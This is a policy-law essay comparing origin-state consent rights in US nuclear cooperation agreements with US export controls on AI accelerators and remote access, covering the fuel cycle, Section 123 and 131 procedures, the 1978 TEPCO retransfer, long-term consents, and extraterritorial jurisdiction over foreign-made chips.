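# Origin-State Consent Rights over Nuclear Material as a Model for Exported AI Chips

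## Nuclear fuel, AI chips and the states with a claim on them

The United States keeps a legal interest in the reactor fuel and reactors it supplies to other countries. The buyer promises to ask for US approval before it chemically separates plutonium from the used fuel or passes the material on to a third country. A *consent right* is the right to approve or refuse a specified act with an item already supplied, and the supplier that holds it is the *origin state*. The United States writes these rights into nuclear cooperation agreements, called 123 agreements after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that sets their terms. Separately, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that no material goes into weapons, under a system called safeguards.

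Since 2022 the United States has also restricted exports of the chips that train and run AI models. Many of these chips now sit in data centers abroad, where companies from third countries rent them remotely. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that requires a license for chips in some data centers that serve Chinese customers, even if the service begins after the chips have arrived. This requirement looks much like a nuclear consent right, though how far the likeness goes depends on facts about both uranium and chips.

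### From uranium ore to spent fuel

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot do so on its own. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and raising the share to that level is called enrichment. Mills first turn the ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and a conversion plant turns the yellowcake into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Centrifuges then spin the gas at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more, which drives the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 toward the wall. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so an enrichment plant links hundreds or thousands of them together. A fuel factory makes the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets and loads them into metal rods, which spend several years in the reactor.

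The same centrifuges can enrich uranium past 5 percent to the levels above 90 percent that bomb designers prefer. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren calculates how much extra work that takes, measured in separative work units. Starting from natural uranium, a kilogram of 5 percent reactor fuel takes 7.29 units and a kilogram of 93 percent bomb material takes 202. A government that already has reactor fuel needs 19.7 kilograms of it to make each kilogram of bomb material. Making that fuel took 19.7 × 7.29, or about 144 units, which is 71 percent of the total work, so 58 units remain.

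Enrichment removes uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, while reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent has 19, so most of the uranium-238 is gone.

By Holdren's figures, the centrifuges that serve one large civilian reactor deliver about 146,000 units of enrichment work a year. A simple bomb needs about 10,000 units and a more efficient design about half that, so the same centrifuges could instead enrich enough uranium each year for about 15 simple bombs or nearly 30 of the more efficient design.

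The second route to a bomb starts inside the reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium, which can be used in both reactor fuel and bombs. Spent fuel contains about 1 percent plutonium, 1 percent uranium-235 and 4 percent radioactive waste, and the rest is uranium-238, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. A large reactor takes in about 20,000 kilograms of fuel a year, which implies that about 200 kilograms of plutonium comes out. A bomb needs only several kilograms, but the plutonium must first be separated from the rest of the spent fuel by a chemical process called *reprocessing*. Supporters of reprocessing want to make new fuel from the plutonium and leftover uranium, and they expect it to leave less waste to bury. Opponents object that any stock of separated plutonium is weapons material, whatever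 its owner intends.

Enrichment and reprocessing are therefore the two steps that worry suppliers. At the other stages, the material is yellowcake, fuel enriched to 5 percent, or spent fuel still in its rods, and nobody can practicably make a nuclear explosive from these. Holdren puts the theoretical minimum for a uranium bomb at around 20 percent enrichment, where the necessary mass would be impractically large. Enrichment and reprocessing can also take place years after a sale, in a plant on the buyer's territory.

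Suppliers have had bargaining power because few countries enrich their own fuel. In 2012, the Congressional Research Service counted 31 countries with commercial nuclear plants. Most of them bought enrichment abroad, and building an enrichment plant looked uneconomic for a country with only a few reactors. A supplier can also avoid part of the problem by taking the fuel back. Russia supplies the fuel for Bushehr, Iran's only nuclear power station, and removes it after use.

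### From chip design to rented computing

An *accelerator* is a chip built for the calculations that AI models require. Its origin is harder to identify than that of a fuel rod. Nvidia, the best-known supplier, designs its accelerators in the United States, but contract manufacturers make them, chiefly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Their factories depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the latest generation. Other firms package the chips and build them into servers. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, cite an estimate that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before it reaches the customer. They place the US advantage in design, and list Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany among the countries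 that control other chokepoints. An accelerator can therefore travel from a Taiwanese factory to an Asian data center without entering the United States, yet the United States claims authority over it because US technology went into making it.

Different parties often own and control the chips in a data center. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes several arrangements in the Gulf. In one, the Emirati company G42 owns and runs the data center while Microsoft operates the cloud software inside it. In another, the Saudi state-owned company HUMAIN is expected to own and operate everything itself, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips. The computing power may also have a separate user, such as a cloud tenant, who sends programs and data over the network and receives the results the same way, without needing to own a chip or visit the building. Export-control lawyers call this *remote access*.

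AI companies rent accelerators to train models and to run them. In *training*, the chips process a very large body of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, to improve its performance. Training a leading model can occupy thousands of linked accelerators for weeks or months. It produces a file of weights, which the company can copy out of the data center and use elsewhere. *Running* the model, which engineers call inference, means loading the finished weights and computing responses to requests. A single response takes far less computing than a training run, but a service with millions of users can need a great many chips.

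The same accelerators can train and run AI models for both civilian and military users, just as the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or weapons. The November 2026 rule accordingly refers to the "training or running" of advanced models, and BIS gives weapons development and cyber-espionage among its reasons. Power-reactor fuel typically contains less than 5 percent uranium-235 and weapons material about 90 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). No comparable number separates harmless computing from dangerous computing, so US officials have mostly relied on indirect measures such as how powerful the chips are, how many a customer can use, and where that customer has its headquarters.

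### Three states and one data center

An invented example helps distinguish the parties. A Malaysian company builds a data center in Johor and fills it with 10,000 accelerators that Nvidia designed and TSMC made in Taiwan. It rents them for a year to an AI company headquartered in Shanghai, which trains a model on them and copies the weights to China.

The United States is the *origin state*, meaning a state that supplied the item or its key technology and claims a say over its later use. Taiwan could reasonably claim the title too, since the chips physically came from there, but the United States is the one asserting continuing control. Malaysia is the *host state*. The data center is on its territory, so its officials can enter the building and its courts have power over the operator. China is the *home state*, where the company using the data center, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters.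 If the Shanghai company had signed the lease through a subsidiary in Singapore, the home state would still be China.

Nuclear supply usually involves only two of these roles, because the utility that runs a reactor normally belongs to the country where the reactor stands. A third country that wants the fuel has to have it shipped, and such a shipment, a *retransfer*, is one of the acts that needs US consent. In the Johor case nothing is shipped to China except data. BIS gave this as the reason for its new rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which describes a need to bring the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. ("Super Intelligence" has been the administration's official term for AI since September 2026.)

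Real cases can be less clear. Quartz (2026) reported that the question in May 2026 was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had acquired advanced Nvidia chips through their foreign subsidiaries without the necessary licenses. US rules already covered purchases of that kind, but the company in the Johor example only rents chips.

### How the two control systems arose

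The United States at first promoted nuclear technology abroad on fairly easy terms. Under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower launched in 1953, it offered other countries help with civilian nuclear work. India was an early beneficiary. Canada agreed in 1955 to provide a research reactor, the United States agreed to provide its heavy water, and the reactor, CIRUS, started up in 1960. According to the Nuclear Museum, CIRUS produced most of the weapons-grade plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in May 1974. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, and the supply terms left room for that claim. The National Security Archive describes the safeguards in the Canadian agreement as minimal, and India had insisted that "any peaceful purposes" included explosives. Supplier governments then tightened their terms and formed a group, at first nicknamed the London Club, to set guidelines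 for nuclear exports. The United States and Canada also threatened to withhold supplies from countries outside the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and O'Mahoney (2020) links the reaction to the test with the decisions of Italy, Japan and South Korea to ratify the treaty. The United States also passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) explains that the act made IAEA safeguards over a non-weapon state's entire nuclear program a condition of new cooperation agreements, and provided for a halt to exports if a country tested a nuclear device. The act also directed the United States to renegotiate its existing agreements.

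Chip controls are much younger and have changed direction several times. They began on October 7, 2022, when BIS restricted exports of advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which Allen and Goldston describe as a reversal of nearly 30 years of trade policy. Nvidia responded with slightly slower chips for Chinese customers. BIS concluded that these were nearly as good for training and widened the controls in October 2023. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world in tiers. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, it made some sales to China possible by moving Nvidia's H200 chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One condition in the Federal Register (2026) applied to use after delivery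 and required the recipient to screen its customers to keep out unauthorized remote users. The November 2026 rule then tightened the treatment of data centers in third countries and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), sees a clear long-term trend toward broader controls, "albeit in fits and starts".

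In both histories, the origin state's trouble came from goods it had already exported. India had been running CIRUS for 14 years when it tested its nuclear device. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained a leading model of 2024 on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the first controls took effect. When BIS clarified in May 2026 that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms needed licenses, an industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips might already have reached Chinese-linked entities abroad. According to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole letting Nvidia's top chips reach Chinese firms abroad*, the guidance did not require data centers already running the chips to stop. A government can block an export, but it is much less clear what say it can keep over the equipment's use once the customer has paid for it and is running it under another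 country's laws.

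## What the United States must approve under a nuclear cooperation agreement

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act lists nine conditions for a nuclear cooperation agreement. Only three of them give the United States a consent right, meaning that the recipient country may take certain actions only with U.S. approval.

| Subject | What the recipient country accepts | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
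| Supplied items | Safeguards on supplied material and equipment for as long as the country has them, even if the agreement ends | Inspection |
| All nuclear material | For a country without nuclear weapons, IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities | Inspection |
| Peaceful use | No use in nuclear explosives or for any other military purpose | Ban |
| Return | The United States may demand its supplies back if the country tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement | Remedy |
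| Retransfer | No transfer to unauthorized persons, or out of the country's control, without US consent | Consent right |
| Physical security | Adequate protection of the material | Duty of care |
| Reprocessing, enrichment and alteration | None without prior US approval | Consent right |
| Storage | Separated plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched above 20 percent kept only in places the United States has approved in advance | Consent right |
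| Sensitive technology | The same conditions for plants built with supplied know-how, such as reprocessing technology | Extension of the other eight |

### The acts that need approval

The retransfer condition covers reactors, fuel, and the plutonium that forms in them. Because it covers transfers to "unauthorized persons", it can apply to a transfer within a single country.

Reprocessing and enrichment need US approval whatever the material is. Material also needs approval to be "otherwise altered in form or content", but only if it is plutonium, uranium-233 (another isotope that can fuel a bomb), uranium enriched above 20 percent, or anything that has been inside a reactor. On this wording, a factory can press fresh uranium enriched to 5 percent into fuel pellets without approval. A laboratory needs approval to cut open a used fuel rod, as does a factory to make separated plutonium into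 new fuel.

The storage condition applies to plutonium already separated from spent fuel. It requires U.S. approval for a vault that holds the separated metal or powder, but not for a reactor's cooling pool, even though the spent fuel rods in the pool contain plutonium.

Suppose a country without nuclear weapons runs a reactor on US fuel and has built its own reprocessing plant. IAEA inspectors work in the plant full time and account for the plutonium, guards protect it, and the utility plans to burn all of it in civilian reactors. The country has kept its promises on safeguards, security and peaceful use. It still needs US approval before it can reprocess the US-supplied fuel, and US officials can refuse even if they suspect no one of wanting a bomb. Reprocessing the fuel without approval would break the agreement, even though the inspectors would have no diversion to report. This requirement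 may not apply to fuel from other suppliers. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* (2023) points out that a standard agreement does not stop a country from reprocessing material it acquired elsewhere.

The requirements are this strict out of concern that governments change. *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (Greenberg, 2019) quotes a House committee that feared "a sudden political shock" could push a country with weapons-usable material into making weapons. Inspectors can confirm that all the plutonium is there today, but they cannot guarantee what a later government will do with it.

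### Licenses, bans, inspections and returns

Four other controls are closely related to the consent rights. One is the export license, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must issue before an export leaves the United States. Section 127 of the act, *Criteria governing United States nuclear exports* in the U.S. Code, requires the NRC to establish, among other things, that the buyer will need US approval to retransfer or reprocess the fuel. The license itself does not approve either act. Refusing a license keeps the buyer from getting the fuel, while refusing consent only limits what the buyer can do with fuel it already has. If the United States approves a retransfer, the new holder must accept the same conditions.

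The agreement has no procedure for approving exceptions to the peaceful-use promise, so no US official can permit a government to use US fuel in a nuclear weapon. The President can propose an agreement that omits one of the nine conditions, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it. According to Kerr and Nikitin, none of the agreements in force took effect that way, although Congress exempted cooperation with India from some of the requirements in a separate 2006 law.

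Under IAEA safeguards, inspectors can report missing material, but they have no authority over whether a country may reprocess what it has.

Section 123 requires the right of return to apply only if a country sets off a nuclear explosion or ends an IAEA safeguards agreement. Reprocessing without approval falls instead under Section 129, titled *Conduct resulting in termination* in the U.S. Code. If the President finds that a country has materially violated its cooperation agreement, US nuclear exports to it must stop. The President can waive this penalty if stopping exports would seriously harm US non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security. Congress then has 60 days of session to overrule the waiver by joint resolution. Because the penalty affects only future exports, the country keeps the plutonium it has already separated.

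### How Washington decides a request

Before 1978, the United States rarely objected to transfers of spent fuel. Britain's energy secretary told Parliament in December 1976 that no supplier had ever refused permission to move Japanese spent fuel to Britain (Hansard 1976). According to a 1979 law-journal account cited by Greenberg, US officials granted such requests "almost as a matter of course". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 replaced this practice with the procedure in Section 131, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Subsequent arrangements*. A *subsequent arrangement* is a decision that a US agency takes under an existing cooperation agreement. The term covers approvals of retransfers, arrangements for storing spent fuel, supply contracts, physical security and a few other matters.

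The Secretary of Energy makes the decision, but needs the agreement of the Secretary of State and must consult the Secretary of Defense and the NRC. If any of the four believes that the arrangement might significantly contribute to proliferation, the State Department must write an unclassified assessment, normally within 60 days. The Secretary of Energy then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with a written finding that the arrangement will not be "inimical to the common defense and security". The arrangement can take effect 15 days later at the earliest.

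Before approving reprocessing, or a retransfer to a third country for reprocessing, the Secretary must also send the reasons to the foreign affairs committees of both houses and wait 15 days. Only days when Congress is in session count, unless the President declares an emergency. A later retransfer of more than 500 grams of the separated plutonium, a small fraction of the several kilograms in a bomb, needs the same report. The committees can hold hearings and write to the President, but they have no vote at this stage, and the approval goes ahead if they do nothing.

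The United States applies a stricter test to reprocessing at newer plants. If a plant had neither processed power-reactor fuel nor received US approval to do so before March 10, 1978, the Secretaries of Energy and State must both judge that the reprocessing will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must make the same judgment about any retransfer of more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium to a country without nuclear weapons. For older plants, the Secretary of Energy need only "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions.

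In judging the risk, the two secretaries must give "foremost consideration" to *timely warning*, meaning whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could turn the material into a bomb. Separated plutonium allows less warning than spent fuel, because a country that diverts spent fuel still has to reprocess it, which takes time and may attract notice.

Timely warning is a stricter aim than that of IAEA safeguards. Greenberg explains that the agency tries to detect a diversion within the time it would take to convert the material for a weapon. Detection near the end of that period would meet the agency's goal but leave other governments almost no time to respond.

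Officials and their critics have disagreed about what counts as timely warning. Leonard Weiss, who worked on the law for Senator John Glenn, concluded that Congress meant an essentially technical test, based on how quickly a country could make a weapon. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, thought the technical estimate crucial but did not go quite as far as Weiss. The Reagan administration also counted political and trade indicators when it assessed Japan. Greenberg objects that these indicators belong to the general judgment of proliferation risk that the act already requires, and that Congress would have had no reason to make timely warning the foremost consideration if it depended on the same evidence. This is a good argument against replacing the technical estimate with trust in a friendly government, but it does not show that politics must be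 left out altogether, because how soon the United States would notice a diversion may well depend on how open the country is.

### Japan's request of August 1978

The first case under the new procedure came from the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which wanted to send 126 spent fuel assemblies from its Fukushima No. 1 station to the British reprocessing site at Windscale. The assemblies contained about 24,000 kilograms of uranium and 118 kilograms of plutonium, which was 236 times the 500-gram threshold and enough in quantity for more than a dozen bombs. The British did not expect to reprocess the fuel for about ten years, so at first it would only move from one storage pool to another.

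The Carter administration had added a test that was not in the statute, approving such requests only if the utility needed to move the fuel, normally because it was running out of room. *Pending Retransfer from Japan to the UK for Reprocessing* (Shea 1978), a staff paper for the NRC's commissioners, describes the shortage at Unit 2. The pool had 820 spaces, and TEPCO said it had to keep 548 free so that it could empty the whole reactor in an emergency. Spent fuel and contaminated parts already filled 269 of the remaining 272, and the next refueling would add 144 assemblies. TEPCO planned to create about 400 more spaces by fitting racks that held the fuel closer together, but it feared finishing late.

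Even after retransferring the 126 assemblies, TEPCO would have been 15 spaces short and would have needed some of the new racks. Without the retransfer, it would have been 141 short. Shea conceded that it might be reasonable to expect TEPCO to install 141 of the 400 new spaces in time, but he recommended that the NRC not object, since the company was expanding its storage in good faith. Two commissioners, Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford, advised against approval because they saw no clear need.

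The Department of Energy notified Congress on August 17. The department applied the weaker test for older plants because the British company had reprocessed power-reactor fuel before 1978. It added that timely warning was hardly in question. The statute refers to the time in which a "non-nuclear-weapon state" could make a bomb, and Britain already had bombs.

Jonathan Bingham, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, wrote to the President on September 15 to object. He and other critics thought the reprocessing plant could not count as an old one because it did not yet exist. The hearings that followed his letter are in the House Committee on International Relations' *Nuclear Fuel Transfer for Reprocessing* (1979). The administration could have gone ahead when the waiting period ended on September 21. Because of Bingham's objection, it held off, and a week later it submitted a new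 analysis under the stricter test and reached the same conclusion.

At the hearings, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, used newer figures to dispute TEPCO's need. The refueling would now add only 96 assemblies, leaving TEPCO 93 spaces short, with eight months to make up the difference. He told the subcommittee that American utilities usually refitted an entire pool in about two weeks. John Deutch of the Department of Energy answered that TEPCO had made a convincing case and could not wait without risking its reactor's operation. The figures seem to support Cochran at least partly, since TEPCO's case depended on its taking several months to refit only a fraction of the pool and still missing the deadline.

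The plutonium raised a separate problem. Once the fuel arrived in Britain, it would come under the US cooperation agreement with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, instead of the one with Japan. The Euratom agreement gave the United States no say over transfers between member countries, several of which had no nuclear weapons. The department closed this gap through the fuel's Japanese owner. The British company would hold the plutonium until it received instructions from Japan, and Japan would promise not to give any without US approval.

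Officials told the subcommittee that any return of the plutonium to Japan would be a new subsequent arrangement, which they would judge on its merits. Jacob Scherr, an attorney with Cochran's group, argued that the United States would find it virtually impossible to refuse once Japan had paid for the reprocessing and the plutonium existed. He had a point about timing, because a supplier can more easily refuse to approve the separation than veto what happens to the plutonium afterward.

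A companion request from the Kansai Electric Power Company did not meet the administration's test, because Kansai had no shortage of space. Officials backed it anyway, mainly because the company had signed its contract with a French plant before US policy changed. Both transfers seem to have gone through. Kerr and Nikitin record TEPCO's transfer as the first subsequent arrangement that the United States approved, and in a document at the National Security Archive, a Japanese minister says he is pleased that the United States has approved twice.

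### One approval for each request, or one for decades

While Japan was negotiating ten-year reprocessing contracts with Britain and France in 1977, Joseph Nye of the State Department told reporters, "I don't think case-by-case and a 10-year contract are consistent." But in June 1982 the Reagan administration's State Department announced that it would grant some approvals for the whole life of a program. Agreements with Sweden and Norway followed in 1984. A much broader agreement with Japan took effect in 1988 and approved reprocessing for 30 years. Critics said the 1978 act did not allow such approvals.

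Greenberg argues that the United States must decide on reprocessing case by case. An agreement must guarantee that no material "will be reprocessed" without prior approval, which he takes to mean approval given after the agreement is signed. He argues that an agreement that requires approval but grants it in advance for all cases would have the same effect as one with no requirement. The word "subsequent" supports this reading, as does Section 131's reference to arrangements "under" an agreement. A House report on the bill described these arrangements as "specific contracts, approvals, authorizations". Congress was also supposed to get a report and a waiting period before each decision, but a single 30-year approval provides them only once, at the start.

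Greenberg's best evidence is the risk test. The secretaries must compare the risk after reprocessing with the risk "at the time that approval is requested". He thinks they could do this for reprocessing in the same year, but not 10 or 30 years later. The GAO reached a similar conclusion in 1988, when it found that nobody could be confident about a country's technical abilities, its safeguards or its relations with the United States over such a period. It judged the long-term consent for Japan incompatible with timely warning, though it did not rule out all long-term consents.

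The text also offers some support for allowing approval long in advance. Section 123 requires "prior" approval but doesn't limit how far ahead it may be given, and an approval given in 1988 is prior to reprocessing in 2010. The comparison with the risk at the time of the request sets a baseline, and a request covering 30 years also has one. Section 131 commits the United States to try to speed up its review when an agreement already contains the terms for reprocessing, so Congress expected some agreements to settle those terms early. The same section disclaims any intention to ban the reprocessing of foreign-owned fuel "permanently or unconditionally".

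These passages only partly support the argument. A promise to review requests faster assumes that there will be requests, and the disclaimer rules out a permanent ban but does not address how often approval is necessary. A neighboring provision, the U.S. Code's *Approval for enrichment after export of source or special nuclear material*, can be read either way. It requires US approval for enriching exported material "except as specifically provided in any agreement for cooperation". A defender of long-term consent can take this exception as a sign that Congress accepted agreements that settle the matter in advance. A critic can reply that Congress could have included the same exception in the rule on reprocessing but did not.

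The President could also have lawfully exempted an agreement from the requirement, but Congress would then have had to vote in favor. An ordinary agreement takes effect unless Congress votes against it, which is far easier for an administration. The long-term consents went through as ordinary agreements, so the administration got much of what an exemption would have given it without needing Congress to vote in favor.

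The act's wording and design seem to favor deciding each time, but that position has lost every contest so far. Opponents challenged the Swedish and Norwegian agreements in court, and in 1985 the judge dismissed the case as a political question without deciding what the statute meant. According to testimony in Wisconsin Project's *Proposed Nuclear Trade Agreement with Japan*, the State and Energy departments supported the Japanese agreement, while the NRC and former Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger opposed it. The Senate rejected a resolution to block it in March 1988 by 53 votes to 30.

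Greenberg concedes that long-term consents are probably safe from legal challenge by now. He reasons that courts defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law and that Congress has accepted the practice for years. The first reason has weakened since he wrote, because the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, but the second still holds. However, the act does not require the United States to grant consent for decades, so an administration that preferred to decide each request separately could negotiate its next agreement on those terms without changing the law.

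## Rights by agreement and rights by regulation

The consent rights in a 123 agreement exist because the recipient's government signed it. Most of the conditions in Section 123 are written as "a guaranty by the cooperating party", and that party is the government. Its promise therefore covers every utility, laboratory and fuel factory in the country. If a utility reprocesses US fuel without approval, its government has broken an international agreement and, under the law of treaties, cannot use its domestic law as an excuse.

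Chip controls, by contrast, rest on regulations that BIS writes and applies to foreign companies, even if the government of the country where the chips are has promised nothing. The United States has bargained with some host governments, notably the United Arab Emirates, but its claim over the chips does not depend on those bargains.

An agreement also limits the origin state. When US officials tried to add the new consent rights to older nuclear agreements after 1978, Euratom resisted, and its new agreement took effect only in 1996. Until then, presidents had to waive the resulting export ban every year. BIS, by contrast, did not need another party's agreement to issue its remote-access rule, which it filed on November 16, 2026 and put into force three days later.

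### How a chip comes under US rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and its *Part 734* lists several ways an item can be "subject to the EAR". Anything inside the United States qualifies, even goods in transit between two other countries. So does anything of US origin, "wherever located". A foreign-made product usually qualifies if controlled US parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries, such as Iran.

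Most Nvidia accelerators are made in Taiwan, so BIS relies mainly on another route, the *foreign direct product rule*, which covers goods made abroad with US technology. The version for advanced chips applies if a chip meets either of two tests. A chip meets the first if it is the direct product of certain controlled technology or software, such as a US chip design. It meets the second if the plant that made it, or any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, is itself the direct product of listed US technology. An accelerator designed entirely outside the United States could therefore come under US rules because of one machine on the production line.

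The chip must also be of a type on the US control list, which excludes most ordinary chips. Finally, someone must know that the chip is going to a covered destination, but this condition excludes almost nothing because the rule covers "any location worldwide". According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule kept this worldwide scope while repealing most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The first foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, and for sixty years such rules mainly affected military goods and satellites. In 2020 BIS began using them against particular customers, starting with the Chinese company Huawei. Seagate, a hard-drive maker incorporated in Ireland, agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei. The drives were ordinary commercial products, and the US case rested on the equipment Seagate used to make them.

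An item subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a license. BIS has jurisdiction over it, and other parts of the regulations determine which transactions need approval. This separation allows the US claim to continue after a sale. A chip that reached its buyer in 2024 without a license stays subject to the EAR through every resale, and BIS can later require approval for its next shipment, or for a new user or use in the same country. Part 734 makes this explicit for software keys, which unlock hardware or renew the right to use it. If BIS imposes a license requirement after the original export, later transfers of both the hardware and its key need a license.

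### The case for a unilateral right

The argument that the United States may hold such a right without the host government's agreement has three premises:

1. A state may set conditions on what it sells abroad.
2. Those conditions bind later holders, including people who never agreed to them.
3. The host state's authority over its own territory does not defeat the conditions.

Few governments would dispute the first premise for goods that leave a state's own territory. World trade rules generally forbid export restrictions, but they exempt measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security. The seller is harder to identify when a chip travels from Taiwan to Malaysia, because Taiwan and the Netherlands could make claims similar to the American one.

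In October 2025, China also announced controls on foreign-made goods in which certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value, and on some goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology. US officials denounced this as a power grab, and China suspended the controls the next month as part of a trade truce. Anyone who thinks US technology justifies a claim over foreign-made goods has to explain why Chinese technology doesn't. One possible answer is that advanced accelerators pose a specific danger, while rare earths are in everything from cars to headphones. But that answer bases the claim on danger rather than origin, so it justifies controls only to the extent that the goods are dangerous.

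The second premise raises the question of when a state may make rules for foreigners abroad. International law requires a genuine connection between the state and what it regulates. The usual connections are its territory, its nationals, conduct with substantial effects at home and, under the *protective principle*, conduct that threatens its security or other basic state functions. A product's origin is not one of them, and in 1982 the European Community told Washington that goods and technology have no nationality. Voetelink (2022) calls the United States by far the most active state in applying export controls to foreigners who act wholly outside its territory. *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)* lists the foreign direct product rules as one of three uses of US law that appear to violate customary international law.

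Defenders of the rules rely on the protective principle. Its standard examples, such as counterfeiting a state's currency or spying on it, are more direct threats than renting out a computer. However, the dangers BIS cites, such as weapons development, do concern security. The chip rule is also easier to defend than the rules aimed at Huawei and other listed companies, because it covers only chips the United States has singled out as sensitive. The company-based rules can in principle block the sale of consumer goods such as robot vacuum cleaners.

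US conduct has weakened this defense. The administration has opened the way to some H200 sales to China itself. In a deal that included China's rare-earth controls, it also suspended for a year a rule extending its restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed firms. A government can reasonably judge some sales safe enough, or trade a security measure for something else, but the more often it does so, the harder it becomes to argue that its security requires control over a data center in a third country. The protective principle probably gives the chip rule an arguable but insecure legal basis.

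No court is likely to settle the matter soon. The International Court of Justice would need US consent to hear such a case, and the World Trade Organization's appeals body has no judges because the United States blocked their appointment. American courts usually defer to the executive on national security, and Congress can override customary international law by statute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President control foreigners' transfers of items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", but that phrase does not specify how far that jurisdiction extends.

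### A second-hand buyer with no US ties

Suppose a Chilean company buys 5,000 advanced Nvidia accelerators at a bankruptcy auction in Santiago. TSMC made them in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese distributor shipped them to Chile in 2024. The buyer has no American owners, staff, lenders or customers, and it has never signed a contract with Nvidia. In 2027 it wants to rent the chips to an AI company headquartered in Shanghai.

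Under US law, the Chilean company needs a license because the November 2026 rule covers such a change of use after export. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule applies whether or not the current holder took part in the original sale. Under international law, the United States would have to rely on the protective principle. It can't rely on territory or nationality, because the company, the auction and the data center are all Chilean, and any effects in the United States depend on what the Shanghai company later does with its model.

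The law of private sales offers the United States little help by analogy. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a patent holder gives up its patent rights in a product by selling it, even if the sale takes place abroad and the buyer accepts restrictions. An export control is public law, so the case does not settle the question, but it shows that conditions of sale don't ordinarily bind later owners. A lender's registered claim on an aircraft can bind the next owner, but only because local law recognizes the claim and the buyer can look it up, and Chile has no register of American claims on chips.

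A defender of the US rule can reply that buyers knew the terms. Contracts for accelerators commonly require compliance with US export law, and the controls are well known, so even a bidder at an auction could have checked them. If the conditions lapsed on resale, a Chinese company could escape them by having a friendly intermediary buy the chips first. This concern is serious, and nuclear agreements deal with it by requiring consent to retransfers.

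Knowing about a rule is different from agreeing to it, however, and nobody buying chips in 2024 could have read the November 2026 rule. In that rule, BIS made assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access, but Morrison Foerster calls those assertions contestable. The defender could say that buyers knew BIS changes its rules often and accepted that risk. On that view, though, the buyer agreed to obey whatever BIS might later decide, whereas a 123 agreement names the acts that need approval.

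Even if the buyer did agree, a company can give up its own rights but not its government's authority. The European Community argued in 1982 that a government misuses freedom of contract to get around the limits on its jurisdiction when it systematically encourages companies to sign clauses submitting to its law. The buyer's knowledge may make the rule fairer to the buyer, but it does not answer Chile's objection.

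Suppose instead that the company had bought US reactor fuel and was located in a country with a 123 agreement. The company still would not have signed anything, but its government would have, and that government has undisputed authority over companies on its territory. A company that disliked the terms would have to raise its objections with its own government.

### When the host state objects

Two countries' laws can apply to the same act, so the host state's authority does not automatically cancel the US rule. Under Bureau of Industry and Security regulations, obeying the EAR does not excuse a company from obeying foreign law, or vice versa. If the host state forbids compliance with the US rule, the company has to break one law or the other.

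In June 1982, to obstruct a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe, the Reagan administration extended US export rules to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology under license, even for contracts they had already signed. Britain used a 1980 law for the protection of trading interests to order several companies not to comply. France ordered the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser to deliver its compressors. A Dutch court found that the US prohibition lacked a sufficient basis in international law and told another American-owned company, Sensor Nederland, to fill an order bound for the Soviet Union. Washington penalized some of the European firms but lifted the measures in November.

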